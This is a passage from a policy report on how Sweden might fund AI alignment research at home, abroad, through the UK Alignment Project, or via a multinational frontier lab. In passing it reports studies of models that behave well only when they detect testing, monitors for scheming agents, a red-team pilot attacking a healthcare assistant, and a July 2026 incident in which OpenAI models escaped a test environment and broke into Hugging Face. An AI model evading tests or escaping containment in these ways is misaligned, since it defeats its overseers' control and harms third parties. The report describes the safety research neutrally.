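The main Swedish research funders generally pay Swedish organisations. The Swedish Research Council's criteria for recipients, *Godkända medelsförvaltare för Vetenskapsrådets bidrag*, require a Swedish registration number, except where governing documents or an agreement provide for payment to a foreign organisation. This suggests that the government could allow such payments through its instructions to the council.

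A Swedish professor may already be able to pay a partner abroad. *Vetenskapsrådets generella villkor för beviljade medel till forskning och forskningsstödjande verksamhet* (2025), the general terms for Swedish Research Council grants awarded from 2026, lets a university pass money to another legal entity that carries out part of the project described in the application. The terms don't explicitly require this entity to be Swedish. The Swedish university remains responsible for how its partner uses and reports the money. The university can't use the grant for stipends or to co-finance a project that has a grant from another research funder. The co-financing rule probably prevents it from adding money to work that a philanthropist already supports.

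Formas, Sweden's council for environmental and agricultural research, can fund work abroad through a grant that a Swedish organisation administers. Its *Career Grant for Early-career Researchers, career age 0–3 years* (2025) requires applicants to spend time at another institution, in Sweden or abroad.

Vinnova is stricter. In its 2026 call *Deepened international collaborations for healthy and resilient societies*, foreign partners could join a project but could not receive the agency's money. Vinnova's general terms (2025) also forbid a grant recipient from financing another participant.

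Within these limits, Vinnova paid for a Swedish–American study of AI agents. AI Sweden worked on it in March and April 2026 with Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Harvard, Brigham Young University, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Utah's AI office. According to AI Sweden's *US-Sweden Pre-Study*, the partners discussed eleven ideas and chose two, on cyberattacks and on the security of custom-built language-model systems. They drafted a proposal to test a digital healthcare assistant in western Sweden by having AI attack it. They also explored a student exchange, but too few funders were interested.

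The next stage, Vinnova's *US collaborations in AI, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity Stage 2*, offered only up to SEK 1 million per project, for at most twelve months. The American partners had to pay their own costs, and the Swedish participants could not buy goods or services from them. Such a call can help a hospital in Gothenburg make contact with a laboratory in Tennessee, but it can't fund an additional researcher at the laboratory.

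### What SEK 100 million a year would buy

At 12.5 kronor to the pound, SEK 100 million is £8 million, more than the British Challenge Fund. To compare the cost of places in Sweden and abroad, we can assume that a junior researcher in Sweden costs SEK 1.5 million a year, the most Formas pays under its career grant. We can also assume that a fellow abroad costs SEK 1.3 million, the Swedish Research Council's figure, and that the host provides supervision for free.

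Employing a researcher in London might cost £160,000 a year: £90,000 in salary, £20,000 in employer's contributions and £50,000 for an office, computing and administration. In the Bay Area, it might cost $300,000: $180,000 in salary, $45,000 in payroll taxes and benefits, and $75,000 for everything else. At ten kronor to the dollar, these totals come to SEK 2 million and SEK 3 million. Both are illustrations rather than survey figures, and a frontier lab would pay much more.

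Some of these people would have done the same work without Swedish money. Their share is probably highest in the Bay Area, where the large philanthropic funders know the field well. Companies also give money, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for eleven recipients through a fund backed by the AI industry. London researchers can apply to several of the same sources and to British public funders. The shares in the table are guesses that reflect this difference in available funding.

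When Sweden pays for a project that a philanthropist would have supported, though, the philanthropist keeps the money and can spend it on another project. The final column allows for this. With a budget *B*, a cost per researcher-year *c*, and a share *p* who would have had funding anyway, the number of extra researcher-years is

N = (B / c)(1 − p + pv)

Here *v* is the value of the replacement project compared with the original. The final column assumes that *v* is 0.7 in London and the Bay Area, where the other funder is likely to stay in AI safety. For the two Swedish options, it assumes that *v* is zero, because a general research funder would probably spend the money on another subject.

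| Use of SEK 100 million | Cost per researcher-year | Researcher-years | Funded anyway | Extra years, ignoring freed money | Extra years, counting freed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in Sweden | SEK 1.5 million | 67 | 20% | 53 | 53 |
| Swedish fellows abroad | SEK 1.3 million | 77 | 30% | 54 | 54 |
| Researchers in London | SEK 2 million | 50 | 40% | 30 | 44 |
| Researchers in the Bay Area | SEK 3 million | 33 | 50% | 17 | 28 |

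Going by the last column, a Bay Area researcher would have to be worth about 1.9 researchers in Sweden to justify the price. Moretti's doubtful estimate, applied earlier to a hub a hundredth the size of San Francisco's, gives a ratio of only about 1.4, so location alone isn't enough. An exceptional team might be worth the price, particularly if it can do something that no Swedish group can. A London researcher would have to be worth only about 1.2 researchers in Sweden.

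Sweden almost certainly could not find enough good people to fill the table's 67 research positions, or its 77 fellowships, in a single year. If the country had supervisors for fifteen doctoral students, as in the earlier illustration, the students would cost SEK 22.5 million at the assumed rate. Ten fellowships would cost another SEK 13 million, though even ten a year would be ambitious for one small subject, given how slowly WASP has produced PhDs across all of AI. The government could spend SEK 62.5 million of the remainder on 25 foreign grants at the Challenge Fund's maximum, leaving SEK 2 million for administration. As fellows returned and began to supervise students, the government could move money from the foreign grants to positions at home.

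### Benefits at home, oversight and foreign control

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why Sweden should pay a salary in London when Swedish hospitals need staff. If the London team publishes its results, Sweden can use them whether or not it contributed. That is true of most basic research, and less of it would happen if every country left the funding to others. A minister will still want a more tangible benefit for Sweden. Even the British government presented its fund, which accepts foreign applicants, as a way to strengthen UK defences and promote growth. A Swedish grant could require the team to host a doctoral student from KTH for three months, test its methods in Swedish, or brief the National Cyber Security Centre before publication. Too many such conditions would put off the best applicants, who have other sources of money.

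Distance makes oversight harder, but the terms of the contract can make up for much of this. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has a template agreement for the Alignment Project, a related joint fund. The agreement requires monthly reports, lets DSIT audit recipients and reclaim money, and releases money only for work the recipient has already done and paid for. Payment in arrears probably protects a funder better than the right to reclaim money, because recovering it through a foreign court would be slow and expensive.

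That protection means the recipient has to spend its own money first. On a £200,000 grant for one year, a team spends almost £17,000 a month. If the grant starts in January, the team claims for that month in mid-February and may wait until mid-March for the money, by which time it has spent about £42,000. A university can cover that, but a new non-profit may not be able to. The Challenge Fund can make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances, and a Swedish fund that wants small teams to apply should offer advance payments more freely.

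The host country's security rules are a more serious problem, because no grant agreement can override them. When the US government cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, a Swedish grant to a Berkeley group would not have restored access for anyone in Stockholm. American export rules generally exempt information that is already public, so a funder can reduce the risk by asking researchers to publish code and data as they work instead of at the end. The Swedish Research Council's terms already forbid contracts with companies from delaying publication by more than two months, or four if someone is applying for a patent. Before the work begins, the parties need to agree on who in Sweden may receive findings that are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards.

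The council can stop paying if a project conflicts with Sweden's foreign, security or defence policy. The Swedish government also wants research funders to be able to weigh the benefits of international work against its risks, including unwanted transfers of critical knowledge and improper influence on research. A British university would rarely raise much concern, but a non-profit that gets most of its income from one frontier lab deserves closer examination, even in a friendly country.

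The funder may also lack the knowledge to choose well. A Swedish official who has never worked on alignment could prefer a famous name or a fluent proposal to a better experiment. Outside reviewers can help, but the field is so small that many of them will be colleagues or competitors of the applicants. ARIA excludes evaluators with a conflict of interest, and a Swedish fund that did the same might have to recruit some reviewers from computer security or statistics. Those reviewers could judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but perhaps not whether it addresses the most important question.

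Sweden needs a few people who know the field to make that second judgement, so the British institute's research sponsors are worth copying. One or two returned fellows could fill the role part-time while continuing their own research. Until Sweden has them, it could start with contracts for products it can test and a few small grants, and ask an independent group to repeat one key experiment from each before renewing the funding.

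## What does a country gain from a shared fund or research agenda?

A ministry with nobody qualified to judge alignment proposals can join a fund whose staff already know the field, but it gives up some control over its money. The main example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched on 30 July 2025 to pay for alignment research anywhere in the world.

### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

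The project began with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public funders, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, set out two broad questions for applicants. One was how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, for instance with a monitor that blocks an AI agent from deleting a company's backups. The other was how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

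Applicants had six weeks to write an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the plan and 200 on the budget. The institute's research sponsors judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The sponsors then had about four weeks to help shortlisted applicants write full proposals. Because sponsors may become attached to projects they helped design, a separate panel assessed the full proposals and a selection board made the final decisions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

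The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than one application in thirteen succeeded. The winners work in only eight countries, according to the British press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

Several of the researchers came to alignment from other subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what changes when a designer can make a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. A Swedish fund would have struggled to attract such applicants or to find reviewers for such different fields.

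The institute announced the awards in February 2026, together with £12 million in new money from OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government body and others. This brought the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. A funder that joins after the review can see which good proposals the fund can't yet afford, so it can more easily judge whether its money would support work that wouldn't otherwise happen. It still has to check whether those applicants have other funding offers.

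£27 million is a large sum for AI safety research. It equals about $36 million, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund typically gives in a year. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development, which is a fair point about priorities.

The fund is much less useful for training people. Most projects last between 6 and 24 months, and its grants can't cover a full four-year doctorate or general staff training. A country short of supervisors would still need its own training programme.

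A contributing country also can't count on the fund continuing. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for that summer. By August the institute's *The Alignment Project* page said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The page gave no reason, but the first round may have used up the money, since the page says over £27 million went to its projects. A partner that had budgeted for a second round would have had to find another use for its money, so a Swedish contribution should come with an agreement on how many rounds it covers.

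### What Canada and Australia bought

Canada contributed up to CA$1 million through the research organisation CIFAR. That is about £550,000, or 2 per cent of the final fund, at the exchange rate used in the Government of Canada's (2025) announcement. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, describes the money as "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research".

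It went to four projects, three led by computer scientists and statisticians and one by a physicist. In one, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is studying how to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect. If a model gives dangerous help once in ten million conversations, a tester who tries ten thousand will almost certainly see no failures, but a company with a hundred million conversations a day should expect ten a day. In another, Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto is using simulated particle-physics data, whose underlying structure is known, to study how AI systems learn.

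Each project receives CA$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). That is about £90,000, a fifth of the fund's average grant. Funding all four projects for the first year costs CA$660,000, which leaves enough of the CA$1 million to extend only two. The researchers also get specialised computing resources and expert support, which CIFAR would otherwise have had to arrange.

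Canada seems to have had real influence over which projects were selected. The fund's rules allow each partner to score proposals by its own criteria, and CIFAR's programme paid for the Canadian projects itself. The published accounts don't show how much the Canadian scores could change the joint ranking.

Canadian research also received money that Canada had not contributed. One of the fund's grants, not among CIFAR's four, went to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.

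Australia is harder to assess. Its AI Safety Institute joined in February 2026, and the British announcements don't say how much it paid. The call had long been closed by then and the winners were ready to be announced, so Australia could have had little influence on the research questions. It could still gain a place among the partners before any later round. One of the Australian institute's stated goals is to shape safe AI development in Australia's interests, and contributing late to a round that may not be repeated is a weak way to do that.

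Germany has benefited without joining. No German body appears among the backers, yet Britain's science ministry is paying five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen for two years to study whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them. A model that detects a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards.

Researchers in any country could apply, including those in Sweden, so a Swedish contribution would have to buy something more than eligibility, such as additional projects, a say in selection or contact with the reviewers. Matching Canada's contribution would cost about SEK 7 million, less than a quarter of one year's running costs for the proposed Swedish institute.

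### Common pot or national return

Partners in a shared fund have to decide whether one country's money can pay for research in another. A common pot funds the best proposals wherever the applicants work. Under a national return rule, the fund must spend each country's contribution on that country's researchers.

Suppose countries A, B and C pay for 10, 5 and 5 grants of equal size. Reviewers rank all the proposals, and 14 of the best 20 come from A, 5 from B and 1 from C.

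| Country | Grants it pays for | Grants from a common pot | Grants under a national return rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 |

With a common pot, C pays for five grants and its researchers win one. The return rule gives them four more by replacing four of A's proposals with lower-ranked ones from C. C gains four research teams that can teach students and advise its ministers, but the fund supports weaker research overall.

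The size of the loss depends on how much worse the replacement proposals are. If each of the four replacements is worth 70 per cent of the proposal it displaces, the fund loses the equivalent of 1.2 good grants. The results are public, so this loss is spread over every country that would have used them. If C would have enjoyed a twentieth of the benefit, its share of the loss is only 0.06 of a grant. Out of self-interest alone, C should nearly always prefer the return rule. A has the opposite interest, because it loses four teams as well as some of the benefit from better research.

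Under a return rule, the quality of the twenty grants would be about the same if C left and funded its own best five proposals while A and B funded fifteen of theirs. C would benefit from joining through better reviewers, shared computing resources and contact between the teams. If C had no alignment experts of its own, the reviewers alone could justify joining, because without them it might not recognise its best five proposals.

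The partners could also agree on a smaller guarantee. If C were promised three grants instead of five, the guarantee would displace only two of A's proposals. Or the partners could set a minimum standard and return C's money if too few of its proposals meet it, so that the fund doesn't pay for poor work just to satisfy the rule.

The Alignment Project mixes the two systems. Canada's contribution worked much like one under a return rule, while British money went to other countries. Anyone may apply, but only eight of the 42 countries with applicants won grants, so a small contributor without a guaranteed return could easily get no grants back.

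If Sweden mainly wants to reduce global risk, contributing to a shared fund makes sense even if no Swedish team wins a grant, but a domestic programme is better if it mainly wants to build its own expertise. Pursuing both goals through a single contribution would probably lead to long negotiations over a modest number of grants.

### How Nordic and EU funders share the money

Sweden already takes part in both kinds of fund. NordForsk, the research funding body under the Nordic Council of Ministers, generally uses a common pot for its joint programmes. National research councils typically supply about two thirds of the money and NordForsk the rest. Its calls usually require partners in at least three Nordic countries, which spreads the money without giving any country a fixed share.

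Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, works similarly on a far larger scale. Member states pay through the EU budget and are not entitled to get the same amount back. Most collaborative projects need at least three organisations in three different countries. The programme's European Research Council funds individual researchers based on the quality of their proposals alone.

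Requiring partners from several countries would help C in the example, since strong groups in A would have a reason to look for colleagues in C. But the requirement may also produce partnerships that exist mainly to satisfy it. Two researchers with a good idea would first have to find institutions abroad, agree on who does what and divide the budget. The Alignment Project avoids this by accepting teams of one or two people.

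A common fund may still include some protection for the countries that pay into it. When Britain rejoined Horizon Europe in 2024 from outside the EU, it negotiated compensation in case its researchers won much less than it contributed. The EU also sets aside about 3 per cent of the programme's budget, separate from the main competition, for countries with weaker research systems. Sweden doesn't qualify because its research system is one of Europe's strongest.

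National agencies in Europe also run joint calls in which they rank proposals together, but each normally funds only its own country's researchers. Research administrators call this a virtual common pot, although it is a form of national return. One agency can run out of money before the others. If a project with Swedish, Danish and Dutch partners ranks third but the Swedish agency has already spent its share on the top two, the project loses its Swedish partner or fails, while a lower-ranked project with no Swedish partner gets funded. Extra EU money can fill some of these gaps.

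The planned Nordic AI centre is smaller. It is meant mainly to help the region develop and use AI, so there is no reason to expect much alignment research from it. AI Sweden's *Government's AI investments mark a first step* (2025) summarises two decisions by the Nordic Council of Ministers. In January 2025 the council intended to give DKK 5 million a year for three years, and by June the centre had secured DKK 30 million. The summaries don't mention a rule for dividing the money between countries.

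NordForsk looks like a better route for a Nordic call for alignment research, because its councils already know how to share money and review proposals. The call would probably need reviewers from Britain or Canada, because five small countries would have few reviewers who aren't colleagues of the applicants.

### Can the fund stay independent of the labs that pay for it?

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total and ten times Canada's contribution. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic and Amazon also supply computing resources. These companies develop or sell the systems whose risks the grantees study. A company could use its position to steer researchers away from embarrassing questions, favour friendly applicants or delay bad news.

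OpenAI probably had little influence on the questions in the first round, because the institute had published its research priorities seven months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence selection and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant.

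OpenAI argues that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders may do as well or better on theory and unconventional ideas. It wants some research that would still matter if today's main methods fail. This division of labour is sensible, but it also suits the company, because outsiders working on game theory are less likely to find faults in its upcoming products than outsiders testing them.

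The Tübingen project shows that the fund supports research on subjects that are awkward for AI companies. It studies whether AI models behave better when they detect a test, which would make companies' own safety results less convincing. The ELLIS Institute names the British ministry as the source of its grant, so no company had to approve spending its own money on that question. Mixing public and private money has this important advantage provided the public share is large enough to cover the work companies would rather not fund.

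The written rules allow companies more influence than OpenAI's statement does. Each funder may score proposals by its own criteria. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* page adds that funders other than the British government may set their own grant terms, and the institute decides restrictions on publication case by case. A company could therefore, in principle, choose a project and limit what its researchers publish. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a Swedish ministry joining a later round should ask for a public list of who paid for each grant and on what terms.

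The advisers need scrutiny too. The UK AI Security Institute says they guide the project's direction and research focus. They include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board; Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind; and Bengio, who founded LawZero, which won a grant. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the advisers may have had no part in choosing winners. Publishing who withdrew from which decisions would help.

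Losing OpenAI as a funder would shrink the project but not end it. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the fund could have paid for about 48 average-sized grants instead of 60. The computing resources could be harder to replace, because Amazon alone offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, and researchers who have built their experiments on one company's service can't always switch quickly.

Companies also pay for outside research without a government partner. The Frontier Model Forum says the industry-backed AI Safety Fund supports Apollo Research's work on monitors for AI agents that may be scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue aims of their own. Such grants can produce good research, but a government that has no part in the fund can't insist on independent selection or publication. A small country worried about company influence therefore has a reason to join a mixed fund and negotiate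 over its rules.

### Influencing the agenda without paying for the research

A country can also try to influence which problems researchers and funders take seriously. Singapore tried this by holding a conference in April 2025, when many AI researchers were already in the city for a large scientific meeting. More than a hundred people from eleven countries took part, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from several frontier labs. The organisers drafted a document, collected participants' comments and published the result in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

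The document divides the field into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what an AI system can do and how much harm it could cause. Development means building systems that behave as intended from the start, and control means monitoring and intervening once a system is in use. The document also identifies subjects on which rivals could cooperate because all would benefit, such as better ways to check that a safety test is reliable.

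Singapore contributed the venue, the organisation and some of the expertise. Luke Ong, a computer scientist at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, helped lead the work. The country's good relations with both Washington and Beijing probably mattered more than the amount it spent. Sweden would find these relations hard to copy because it belongs to the EU and NATO.

The International AI Safety Report gives more countries a smaller role. It came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, a writing team drafted the chapters with help from specialists, and an advisory panel of national and international nominees commented on the drafts. New Zealand, Ireland and Rwanda each had a nominee on the panel. Sweden did not, though it had some indirect representation through the EU's nominee.

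A panel member can point out missing evidence or an unclear passage, but she can't dictate the conclusions because the independent experts decide what the report contains. Taking part also gives her government someone who has followed the arguments closely and knows the people making them, which is worth part of one expert's time even if her comments change little.

It is much less certain that either document has affected funding. The International AI Safety Report doesn't recommend policies, and the Singapore Consensus covers so much of the field that almost any safety grant would match one of its priorities, so a match is weak evidence of influence. It would be better evidence if a funder cited the document when changing a call for proposals, or started funding a subject it had previously ignored.

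The Alignment Project opened less than three months after Singapore published its consensus, so it is a natural place to look for signs of influence. Neither the Government of Canada announcement nor the UK AI Security Institute's guidance to applicants mentions either document. In its research agenda, The Alignment Project says it deliberately focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. That is almost the opposite of funding what a hundred experts can agree on, though ideas could travel informally between all three through Bengio, who was involved in each.

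The people who write a call for proposals probably have more influence than those who sign a general list of priorities. Sweden could offer the British institute a researcher for six months to help draft the next call, and ask for a section on testing models in small languages. If the institute declined, NordForsk could use the same section in its own call.

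## Could several countries build a frontier lab together?

A Swedish researcher who helped write a British call for proposals would still have no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its next model. In August 2026, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, of a working group on AI governance at Uppsala University, argued that countries like Sweden should pool compute, energy, talent and data to train their own frontier models.

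The idea comes from a memo that Hatz wrote with 28 others, including Yoshua Bengio. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have significant talent, data and compute but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They think such a country has two bad options. If it adopts American or Chinese models, it depends on suppliers that can cut it off, as happened in June 2026. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces may fall behind.

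### What members would contribute and receive

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would start with a few countries and admit more once the common institutions work. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and its strong technology and finance sectors. Other members might bring more chips, specialised data or industrial skills.

The memo leaves most of the terms to the founding members. It suggests learning from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members pay roughly in proportion to national income. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their licences and access could depend on how much they put in. Governments would oversee the lab's managers without voting on every decision. The memo proposes fewer main sites than members so that each site has a critical mass of talent, which means some countries would pay without hosting one.

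If access depends on contributions, a small member such as Sweden would be among the last to get it whenever demand exceeded capacity. Sweden would want its own copy of each trained model, because the memo allows for a central body that runs the models for everyone. Under that arrangement, Sweden would depend on its partners instead of Washington.

CERN is an imperfect model for such a lab. Its physicists publish their results and have no product to sell, while the memo acknowledges that frontier developers rely heavily on trade secrets. Airbus, which European countries formed to compete with the dominant aircraft manufacturers, is a closer parallel. Chatham House describes growing interest in a jointly governed AI model along those lines, but says that the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader".

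In 2024, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, proposed an AI incubator similar to CERN's, according to World Commerce Review's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan want middle powers to coordinate energy, compute, data and talent, building on a non-profit that already gives the public access to open-source models.

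### How separate data centres train one model

No single European site can supply enough power for a frontier training run, so the Uppsala proposal relies on distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on the same model. If Linköping and Turin did this, each would hold a full copy of the model and train it on different text. In conventional training, both sites calculate how every parameter should change after each small batch of text, average the changes and apply the average to their copies.

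For a model with 72 billion parameters, at 32 bits each, every site must send 288 gigabytes per exchange. This would take 38 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. With an exchange at every step, a run of 100,000 steps would spend more than seven years sending data.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which lets each site train alone for many steps. The sites then exchange only the total change since they last agreed. If *w* is a parameter's value at the start of the round, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes at the two sites, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their shares of the text processed, the new value is

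w′ = w + η(p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂)

Here η controls how much of the average change the sites apply. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, Linköping raises it to 1.10, and Turin raises it to 1.04. With equal shares and η set to 1, both sites start the next round at 1.07. The full method also carries over part of the previous round's change.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers found sites could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

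Newer methods also shrink each message. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. Sparsification sends only the largest changes, and the site saves the rest to add to later messages. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. It divided most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only 64 values from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. At that rate, the 288 gigabytes become about 2, which a one-gigabit connection can send in 16 seconds. The sites also exchanged data only once every 30 steps.

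Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join over the ordinary internet, and the participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent but did better on several other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B's result is good for the method but far from the frontier. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

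Companies have also trained models across their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In the company's tests, models trained with its new method averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

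Public supercomputers are harder to combine because they have different chips, separate queues and their own rules. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained a small model across machines in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same model trained on a single machine. A run using only the Dutch and Finnish machines took almost 20 hours, while a run on the Dutch machine alone took less than 6. Palanciyan and colleagues call the approach "operational rather than competitive". EuroHPC JU's *Federated Training of a 32B-Parameter LLM Across Heterogeneous European HPCs* describes a planned European test with a model about fifty times as large.

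### Does Europe have enough chips?

Better methods for combining data centres don't supply more chips. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report from the research institute RAND (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), says that Europe had operational capacity equivalent to about 123,000 H100s at the beginning of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. It projects about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States by 2030. On these figures, the ratio would fall from about eleven to one to six to one, but the absolute gap would grow from 1.3 million to 16 million.

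Even so, Europe's present stock of chips could in principle train a large model. The largest known training run as of late 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to a comparison in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* At the speed per chip assumed earlier in this report, 123,000 H100s would need about four months to match it. If splitting the run across eight sites wasted a third of the compute, it would take about six months.

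Every company, hospital and university in Europe would have to stop using those chips in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. After one more year at that pace, a frontier training run on the same chips would take almost twenty months instead of four. A lab also needs chips for experiments before the final training run and for serving users afterwards.

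Distributed training helps more with Europe's other difficulties. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele say that electricity companies are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one huge one, and that applications for grid connections can proceed in several countries at once. More governments could also host part of the project, which should make it easier to agree on. These expectations are sensible, but no group of states has yet tested them by training a frontier model. The evidence also comes largely from supporters of the idea, including Andersson Lipcsey, who co-wrote the Uppsala proposal, and Negele, who co-wrote the memo.

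### What it would cost

Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading chip cluster $20.6 billion. They extend past growth rates from a single starting point in 2025 and urge caution about the results. Neither figure is a lab's annual budget, and the training run estimate excludes staff costs.

In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a jointly built frontier lab would cost about $500 billion over four years. He says his numbers could be off by a lot but should be the right order of magnitude.

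| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented compute until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the work | $3 billion |

The largest item would buy about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each did the work of two H100s, the project would need almost twice the capacity that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect all of Europe to have in 2030. Leicht also told Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion.

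The estimate for staff is high because the lab would have to recruit people from American companies and match the shares they would give up. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruitment. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who emigrated decades ago, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would return.

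The two estimates differ largely because they assume different ways of competing. Abecassis and colleagues would pursue new methods that need less compute, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht thinks a better-funded American lab would probably find any such method first. Even if it didn't, it could copy a published one and run it on far more chips. A more efficient method would therefore make it easier to train a good model, but wouldn't necessarily help the partnership catch up.

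Governments have committed far less than either approach would need to stay at the frontier. On 30 July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion in private money. The total, about $35 billion, is 7 per cent of Leicht's estimate, and companies would use much of the capacity for other work. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $35 billion every eighteen days.

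Europe may have problems besides money. A policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, criticises the European Commission for seeming to assume that Europe lags mainly because it lacks compute.

If the EU, Canada and Australia paid in proportion to GDP, Sweden's share would be about SEK 33 billion a year, or 70 per cent of what the Swedish government set aside for research and development in 2024. Leicht considers these three the most likely founders. If their economies total about $25 trillion, Sweden would contribute 2.7 per cent, which is about $13 billion over four years.

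Leicht notes that rich countries have borrowed on this scale in emergencies, and thinks a broad coalition could afford it. He doesn't expect them to try, because finance ministries would be paying for a speculative project with no clear customers. The United States could also stop the project by restricting sales of Nvidia chips. Leicht proposes countering that with a threat to withhold European chip-making machines. Brookings advises against using such supplies as leverage, because that could provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

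Renting American chips wouldn't remove this risk. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). If the bill became law, a partnership renting chips could lose access to them halfway through a training run.

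### Would another frontier lab make AI safer?

A government might accept the cost if the lab reduced the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey cite this incident and argue that safety depends on decisions made during training and testing, such as rewarding honesty and taking care not to reinforce bad behaviour. Members of a partnership could insist on these precautions.

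But they could do so only for their own models. A Swedish vote on the board of a European lab wouldn't have secured OpenAI's test environment. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the partnership could influence other developers indirectly, by giving its members more weight in international negotiations and attracting researchers who want a more responsible employer. Both effects depend on the lab being good enough for governments and researchers to take it seriously.

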